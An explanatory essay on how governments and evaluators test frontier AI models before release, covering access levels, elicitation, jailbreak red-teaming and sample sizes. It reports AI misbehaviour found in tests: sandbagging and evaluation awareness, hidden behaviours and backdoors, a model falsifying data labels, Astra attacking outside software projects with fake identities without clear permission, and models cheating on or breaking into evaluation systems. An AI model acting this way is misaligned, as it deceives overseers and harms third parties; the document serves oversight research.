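De Mooy proposes publishing a simple screen and keeping the detailed tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the public screen could be an amount of compute or a kind of capability, which officials would update as the technology changed. De Mooy would combine this screen with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for significant changes after training, and would consider how widely and in what form the developer releases the model.

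Publishing the rule that decides which models are tested seems better than keeping everything secret, because only the test questions need to be hidden to prevent developers from training for the test. Officials should probably set the threshold low, since a harmless model above it undergoes an unnecessary test, whereas a dangerous one below it may get no test at all. A threshold of 10^25 training operations would catch a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 but miss an equally capable one trained with fewer than 10^25. Adding a public capability test might catch both, though developers could then train their models to fail it.

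### When an update counts as a new model

Developers keep changing models after release, so a trigger also needs a rule for updates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 already included versions 4.7 and 4.8 in its comparisons. Full 30-day reviews of all three would have taken about three of those five months, unless they overlapped with development. But if only models with new names needed review, a developer could release a large improvement as a minor version.

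The EU again relies partly on compute. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a developer's later training of a model as part of the same model's life cycle. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 2.4 × 10^25 model, that is 8 × 10^24 operations. A company could use 10^24 operations to make the model better at hacking and stay well below the limit.

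Executive Order 14409 contains no rule for model updates. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require fresh access before a developer deploys a substantially modified version, so its scope would depend heavily on how "substantially" is defined. One solution would be to run a short, fixed set of tests on every update and repeat the full evaluation if the score rose by more than a set margin. This could also catch improvements that involve no training, such as new tools or a larger token budget. Weakened safeguards would need a separate check because they can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

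Such a rule works only if the government hears about the update. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release, Axios reported. This makes it more likely that the government tests what the public gets, but it doesn't cover later changes. A rule triggered by release may also never apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

### Open-weight and foreign models

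Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a particular problem for testing before release. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to join a voluntary American programme. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

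But the framework leaves out American open-weight models too, which is harder to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for these models because a developer can't recall weights that people have already copied, whereas it can repair or withdraw a closed model. The exclusion does spare open-weight developers a review that might slow them down as they try to catch up with the leaders.

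According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add them. The change would still apply only to developers willing to cooperate.

CAISI has therefore tested leading Chinese models after their release. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That December, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a month earlier. The model solved 40 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, against 73.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

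Later evaluations estimated the gap at several months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. On cyber tasks, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was about four months old.

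Whether the gap is growing or shrinking depends on the measure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the DeepSeek result as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. But in July the AI Security Institute (AISI) put open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) discusses the finding in *Import AI 465*. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for the study because, when they were released, they were candidates for the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capability. CAISI's eight-month figure described one model's overall ability, so the overall gap could have widened while the cyber gap narrowed.

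Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which gave evaluators a rare chance to test an open-weight model before its weights were public. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evaluators gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

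Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence of a threat to small, weakly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber capability was less certain than those for other models. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

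Once a model's weights are public, evaluators can test it without the developer's permission and for as long as they like. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. But users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so the developer can't reliably fix weaknesses that evaluators find in those safeguards.

Testing is still useful for warning people. CAISI tested how easily models could be hijacked, for example through instructions planted in an email. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, but easier than the American closed models it tested. A company choosing a model for its staff could use that information.

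Defenders can also use the measured gaps to plan. If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed models in cyber capability, a dangerous skill that evaluators find in a new closed model could be available to anyone, without safeguards, about four months after that model's release. Software companies would then have a rough deadline for fixing the flaws that such a model can exploit.

Outsiders get these benefits only if CAISI publishes its results. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, so any such instruction either did not cover Chinese models or took effect later. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

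## What evaluators are allowed to see and do

Once a model qualifies for testing, its developer and the government have to agree on what evaluators can do with it and what the developer will tell them about it. NIST has published little about either, except that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards. Such secrecy is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually give outside assessors non-public access through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

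Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model from information about it, since a developer can provide a lot of one and little of the other. They classify model access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but these labels have no standard meaning. They use "grey-box" for people who can see some of the model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for investigators who have a system's logs and hidden instructions but none of the model's internals. If an agreement promised "grey-box access" without defining it, the two sides could expect quite different things.

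### From public access to white-box access

Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, each with four possible answers, and it replies every time that it can't help. They need to find out whether it is refusing questions it could answer correctly or is unable to answer them.

With public access, evaluators can't tell, because the refusal looks the same in both cases. Limits on how many requests a customer can send may also stop them from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. Public access exposes only what customers can already see.

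With black-box access before release, evaluators still see only what the model writes, but they can learn far more than they could from the public product. The developer can switch off the filters and show them the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In the example, this text might show the model identifying the right answer and then deciding not to give it. The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, even a harmful one. If that version got 70 of the 100 questions right, evaluators would know that the model had the knowledge, since guessing would get only about 25 right.

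This access reveals little about how the developer built the model, although a rival could use the reasoning text to train its own model. The helpful-only version is a bigger risk because a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a real attack.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If the helpful-only version got only 27 questions right, it might lack the relevant knowledge. But the evaluators might also have prompted it poorly, or the developer might have trained the model to suppress this knowledge without fully removing it. Evaluators can keep trying new prompts, but they can't test every possible one.

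Grey-box access gives evaluators other ways to check whether a model knows an answer it refuses to give. One is to look at log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to every token it could produce next. Suppose that on a multiple-choice question, the original, refusing model gives a 99 per cent probability to the first word of a refusal, 0.9 per cent to the letter of the correct answer and 0.1 per cent to the three wrong letters combined. It would nearly always refuse, but evaluators who set the refusal aside can see that it puts 90 per cent of the remaining probability on the correct answer. A model could favour the correct answer by luck on one question, but not on most of 100.

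Log-probabilities also help evaluators detect rare outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators who make 100 attempts have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With log-probabilities, they can calculate the 0.1 per cent probability directly, as long as the answer is short and they know which answer to check for.

Evaluators with grey-box access can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose. This helps them tell whether a low score reflects missing knowledge or suppressed knowledge. If a little training on other biology material raised the score from 27 to 65, most of the answers were probably already in the model.

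The developer reveals more at this level. Log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and a leaked record of successful fine-tuning would show attackers how to bypass the model's refusals.

White-box access lets evaluators see and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can also see its gradients, which show how small changes to those numbers or to the weights would affect the output, and they can choose what the model is rewarded for during fine-tuning. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) shows how activations can reveal knowledge that a model withholds. When asked to state the user's gender, a secret-keeping model replied that it had no information about this, while its activations carried strong signals for "female". Evaluators could look for similar signs of the correct answers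 to the 100 biology questions. If prompting, fine-tuning and the activations all revealed no sign of the answers, evaluators could be much more confident, though not certain, that the model lacked the knowledge.

White-box access carries the greatest security risk, because someone with enough activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators use selected white-box tools through an API.

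According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. But anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The US government may therefore be able to examine some Chinese models more closely than the leading American ones.

### Why evaluators need versions with and without safeguards

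A helpful-only version answers a different question from the version that the public will get. The first measures capability and the second measures protection.

Suppose the version planned for release completes 2 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks. If the helpful-only version also completes 2 per cent, the model isn't very good at these attacks, so a jailbreak would matter little. If the helpful-only version completes 60 per cent, the safeguards are blocking almost all of the attacks the model could carry out, and one good jailbreak could give an attacker most of that ability. Evaluators who tested only the release version would get the same score in both cases.

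Without a reduced-safeguard version, evaluators have to reword their questions until the model stops refusing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, allows this. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU developed the guidance together, and it warns that evaluators can seriously misjudge a model without good elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. But rewording takes time, and evaluators can't be sure that the refusals they removed were the only thing holding the score down. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how many of their results were affected by refusals.

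To test how well the safeguards work, evaluators have to attack the version the developer plans to release, with its filters on, because the helpful-only version lacks some of the safeguards. When AISI's red-teamers did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had given them, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

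Developers generally accept this division. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, says that companies typically assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and that outsiders can help at both stages. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside cyber and biology testers used models both with and without safeguards.

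Evaluators also benefit from seeing both early and final versions of a model, because they can begin testing sooner and then check that their findings still hold. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it gave assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. The American and British institutes had access to these versions too.

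### Whether deeper access changes the findings

The strongest evidence for deeper access comes from experiments on knowledge that developers have tried to remove from models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. These versions had been trained with eight methods to "unlearn" hazardous biology. The researchers, some of whom worked at AISI, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

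The original model answered 70 per cent of the biology questions correctly. The method that best removed biology knowledge while preserving other abilities cut the score to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 per cent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. Evaluators limited to prompts would have concluded that the model had lost almost all its biology knowledge, when it still had nearly all of it.

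The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as AISI's own private prompt attack on 60. It took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step is probably far too little training to teach a model that much new biology.

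One version partly resisted fine-tuning, but it didn't write fluently enough for its developer to sell it. All 65 versions came from the same small model, so frontier models might behave differently.

Charnock and colleagues cite this study in support of white-box access. But they classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box access, so much of the benefit that Che and colleagues measured doesn't require full access to the model's internals.

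The evidence for looking inside a model is more mixed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best black-box tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

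White-box tools helped less. On models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, which changed activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The agent often used the tools too little or couldn't separate useful signals from noise.

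These results are compatible with those of Che and colleagues, who knew which knowledge they wanted to recover, a task well suited to fine-tuning. The agent in AuditBench had no specific target, so trying a wide range of prompts was more useful. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable investigator might get more from white-box tools.

The tools are improving too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. These models matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tests of uncovering secrets. But researchers had deliberately planted the secrets, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether such results carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Research on models trained to hide their abilities also favours deeper access.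 *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports recovering hidden abilities through further training, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering them by changing activations, though there are similar doubts about whether these results carry over to natural cases.

The best public evidence on frontier models concerns reasoning text. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately answer badly if it had reason to think that a high score could block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of samples, its reasoning text contained at least moderate signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, compared with none in a control condition. Apollo couldn't have known this from the answers alone, and OpenAI said it was a reason not to read too much into the reassuring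 result.

A closer look can also lower an estimate of what a model can do. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### What developers tell evaluators

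Evaluators may also need information that testing cannot reveal. Charnock and colleagues group it into four kinds: how the developer will deploy the model, what went into its training data, what the developer's own tests found, and how the safeguards work.

The most basic deployment detail is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. If evaluators can see that the prompt includes instructions to avoid biology, they know a refusal may come from those instructions and not from a lack of knowledge. They also need to know which tools the finished product will have, because a model that can search the web or run programs may do things it can't do by writing text alone. Sharing the full design of the software around the model is riskier for the developer, because that software can improve performance a lot and rivals could copy it.

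Information about training data helps evaluators judge whether a low score is plausible. If the developer removed virology papers before training, a model that does badly on virology questions may know little about the subject. If the developer left them in, evaluators should suspect their own methods first. No frontier company appears to have given evaluators more than basic facts about its data, such as which topics it excluded. A full account could reveal how the company selects and prepares data, which is valuable to competitors.

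Evaluators who see the developer's own test results can spot disagreements and mistakes. Some companies may only confirm or deny a specific point. OpenAI, for instance, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full reports and transcripts are more useful because they can show that a company ran its tests with safeguards on, which would make the model look less capable than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, which developers could also use to brief evaluators.

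Reviewing a developer's work is sometimes more practical than repeating it. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might, to estimate how dangerous they could become. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such an experiment. OpenAI therefore spent several weeks sharing its methods and test transcripts with outside assessors, and changed its final fine-tuning process in response to their advice. The weakness is that the assessors depend on what the company chooses to show them.

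Red-teaming is more efficient when testers know the details of a model's safeguards. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. Testers who can see the scores can reword a dangerous request until it scores 0.79, while testers who can't see them have to guess why each attempt failed. An attacker would want the same information, so a leak could be damaging. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with filter scores, known weaknesses and details of the design.

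Information about a model can't fully replace access to it. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with black-box access would find a backdoor very hard to detect even if they had all the training data. Evaluators also need time to use the information they receive, so extensive documentation is of little use in a test that lasts only a few days.

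### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group model access and information into three levels, each including everything in the previous one. They link these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which allows companies to provide appropriate access through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods.

| Level | Model access | Information | Suitable releases | Standard in the EU Code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
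|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reasoning text, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and filters that evaluators can switch off | System prompt, tools, broad training topics, statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, log-probabilities and filter responses | Settings used when the model runs, detailed methods behind internal results | Significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
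| AL3 | White-box, with full access to activations, gradients and filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues assume that evaluators have at least 20 business days at all three levels. They describe the lowest level, AL1, as "minimal information", but this is a little misleading because AL1 includes the design and performance of safeguards, which they class elsewhere as "substantial".

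Charnock and colleagues' link to the Code is their own interpretation, and parts of the text fit it poorly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, defines best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology. But it lists activations and gradients alongside reasoning text as things evaluators should get "as appropriate". Nothing in the list suggests that activations and gradients are more experimental than the rest, yet Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to them for AL3.

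AL1 may also be too low a minimum. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as one example of how to achieve it, but AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the "best practice" standard may not be enough to comply and that people can reasonably read the Code in different ways.

The Code doesn't bind anyone in an American or British access arrangement, but CAISI and AISI could use the three levels to tell the public how closely they examined a model, without revealing what they found.

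The Code also contains a more practical test of how much access is enough. Evaluators must be able to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it, attackers will be able to fine-tune it too, so evaluators need at least AL2. Attackers would normally have only prompts for a closed model without fine-tuning, but AL1 may still not be enough, because someone could steal the weights and evaluators can't anticipate every prompt that attackers will invent after release. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning usually recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack, so it can give evaluators a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve.

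AL2 therefore seems a better default than AL1 for major new models. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer it now without serious security risks. The case for making AL3 routine is weaker until white-box tools work more consistently, though AL3 could be worth the extra risk when a release depends on whether a low score is accurate.

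## Running a test before release

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two institutes also test the same model separately. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, called a system card, has separate sections on CAISI's and AISI's cyber evaluations. A test goes through roughly the same stages whoever runs it, from agreeing the scope to writing up the results, and evaluators can lose days at any of them.

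### From notice to the first run

When a developer tells evaluators that a model is coming, the two sides have to agree on which risks to test, which versions of the model the evaluators will get, and what they may publish. METR (2026) reports that for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version through an API, along with the model's raw reasoning text, a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report.

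The agreed scope can leave out a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI tests of how the model behaves and whether a monitor could follow its reasoning, but a private firm, Irregular, did the outside testing of the model's hacking ability. The card mentions a kind of monitoring that AISI "intends to use during cyber evaluations", so AISI had apparently not finished its own cyber tests when OpenAI released the model.

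Evaluators then connect the model to their test environment. A model that acts as an agent needs a harness, software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. If the harness loses some of those results, the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. OpenAI's guide for METR included instructions for setting up Codex, the company's own harness. Such instructions should save outside testers some trial and error.

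Other faults appear only once testing has started. AISI planned to rely on summaries of Astra's reasoning to monitor the model during its cyber tests, but found that the API didn't consistently return them. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing. Evaluators who spent a day tracking down a fault like this would lose a fifth of a five-day testing period.

### Tasks, budgets and human baselines

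Most tasks have to be ready before the model arrives. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat failed runs. AISI did develop a new test for Astra, but it could build on cases it had recently seen and simulation software it already had.

Tests also become less informative as they age. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The test therefore can't distinguish Astra from a better model. OpenAI thinks that Astra's memory of published flaws may also have inflated the score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI added a second set of flaws that became public only after the model's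 knowledge cutoff.

CAISI handles this problem by including tests that developers can't easily train on. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 used nine benchmarks in five fields, and CAISI describes two of them as held-out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

Evaluators also have to set a limit on how many tokens the model may use on each task. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit is 2.5 million tokens for short, self-contained hacking tasks and 100 million for simulated attacks on whole networks. The lower limit makes new models comparable with old ones, but it understates what new models can do. Without the lower limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task has to be before they start to fail. Officials need the higher limit to judge how dangerous a model is, and a limit that stays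 the same from year to year to track the pace of progress.

AISI expresses scores in human terms by estimating how long an expert would take on each of the short tasks. It has timed experts on more than a third of them and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. With the 2.5-million-token limit, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimates are much less reliable for the best models, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for those. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all six every time, so AISI can't determine its limit from these tasks.

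### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability before deployment. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI ran each of the harder tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

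The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

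Mythos Preview failed the other simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached those systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack them.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off security alerts. These conditions made the attacks easier than real ones. The token limit made them harder, since the model was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens.

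### When the tested model changes

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best AI can do. An official who had read only the first report would have believed that the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower.

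However, ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate of 45 per cent on The Last Ones, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation, but the results don't measure precisely how much better the newer checkpoint was.

Developers often keep working on a model while outsiders test it, so evaluators may receive several versions. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, presents results for a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate". Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative" version of Astra. Evaluators who test such versions mostly have to trust the developer's judgement that later changes are too small to matter.

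A difference between the tested checkpoint and the released model is more worrying after a low score than after a high one. If an early checkpoint can carry out an attack, the released model probably can too, although its safeguards may be better. But a few more weeks of training might give the released model an ability that the checkpoint lacked. Evaluators should identify the checkpoint behind each published result so that readers know whether the score came from the released model.

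### How many runs are enough

Evaluators need very few runs to prove that a model can do something, because one success, such as a completed attack, is enough. They need far more runs to show that a model rarely or never does something.

If a model has the same probability p of misbehaving in each run, and evaluators see no misbehaviour in n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/n. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

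| Runs without misbehaviour | 95 per cent upper bound on the rate | Cases per million similar tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A hundred clean runs may be enough when testing for a minor fault, such as a badly formatted answer, but they are far too few for behaviour that could do serious damage the first time it happened, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. Even after 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1,000 break-ins per million tasks.

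Apollo Research tested two OpenAI models on a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to reveal the problem. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, and a test of only 100 runs would have had about an 84 per cent chance of finding no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. This puts the upper bound on its falsification rate with those prompts at about 0.015 per cent.

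But a bound applies only to the situations that evaluators tested. If they run 30 scenarios 100 times each and see no misbehaviour, the 3,000 clean runs are good evidence about those 30 scenarios. They have still sampled only 30 scenarios, so by the same formula up to about 10 per cent of similar scenarios could produce the misbehaviour.

AISI's new test of Astra shows how much a model's situation can affect its behaviour. AISI placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would attack open-source software projects outside the exercise. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. It wrote malicious code for the projects, invented fake identities, and made legitimate contributions first to win the developers'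 trust. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4 per cent. The true rate under this wording is plausibly between about 0.05 and 1.4 per cent. Evaluators who had used only the stricter wording would have reported a rate 30 times lower, and thousands more runs with that wording would not have revealed the higher rate. Varying the instructions is often a better use of time than repeating the same ones.

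AISI cautions that Astra may behave differently outside a simulation. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment might not be real, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently in every run from how it would in real use.

Running a long task many times also takes a lot of compute. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use up to 1 billion tokens, so 3,000 attempts could use up to 300 billion. Evaluators can use a few long attempts to find out what a model can do, and many short simulations to estimate how often it misbehaves. AISI has released optstop, a tool that stops a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough.

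### Checking the results and writing them up

A score can be wrong even when the software worked, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most prone to searching the internet for solutions. One model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems during a task that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve.

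Evaluators have to check how the model got its answers, which can take longer than running the tests. METR found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated runs where it suspected cheating. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates the model's skill, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Publishing the result under both rules would show readers how much the choice affects it. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

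The developer usually sees the findings before the public does. It can point out a wrong setting or a detail that would help attackers, but a developer with a right of approval could also block or soften criticism. METR at least disclosed that OpenAI had this right. The system card for Astra includes AISI's finding about attacks on open-source projects, which gives some reassurance that OpenAI doesn't remove every unflattering finding.

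In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI presents its own results beside the developer's claims and comments on where they differ. Z.ai, the developer, had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but judged its overall capabilities to be similar to those of the older GPT-5.2. CAISI could easily make this comparison for a Chinese model whose weights were public, but for an unreleased American model it would probably need the developer's agreement to publish the company's figures.

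Mistakes can get through all of these checks. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. If a developer can misconfigure a test of its own model, a government team with a few days' access can too, so the team also needs a way to publish corrections to its reports.

### How much time evaluators get

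Developers don't consistently publish the length of testing windows, and the figures that are public are mostly short.

| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | A week at most |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | "Limited", with no figure |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AISI | None |

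The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Charnock and colleagues, who give it as less than a week in one place and one week in another. The figures for Astra come from OpenAI, which adds that Apollo had high-volume access with visible reasoning text on only two of the three days. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports the case of Mythos 5.1. An outside tester would have had much to examine, since Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5.

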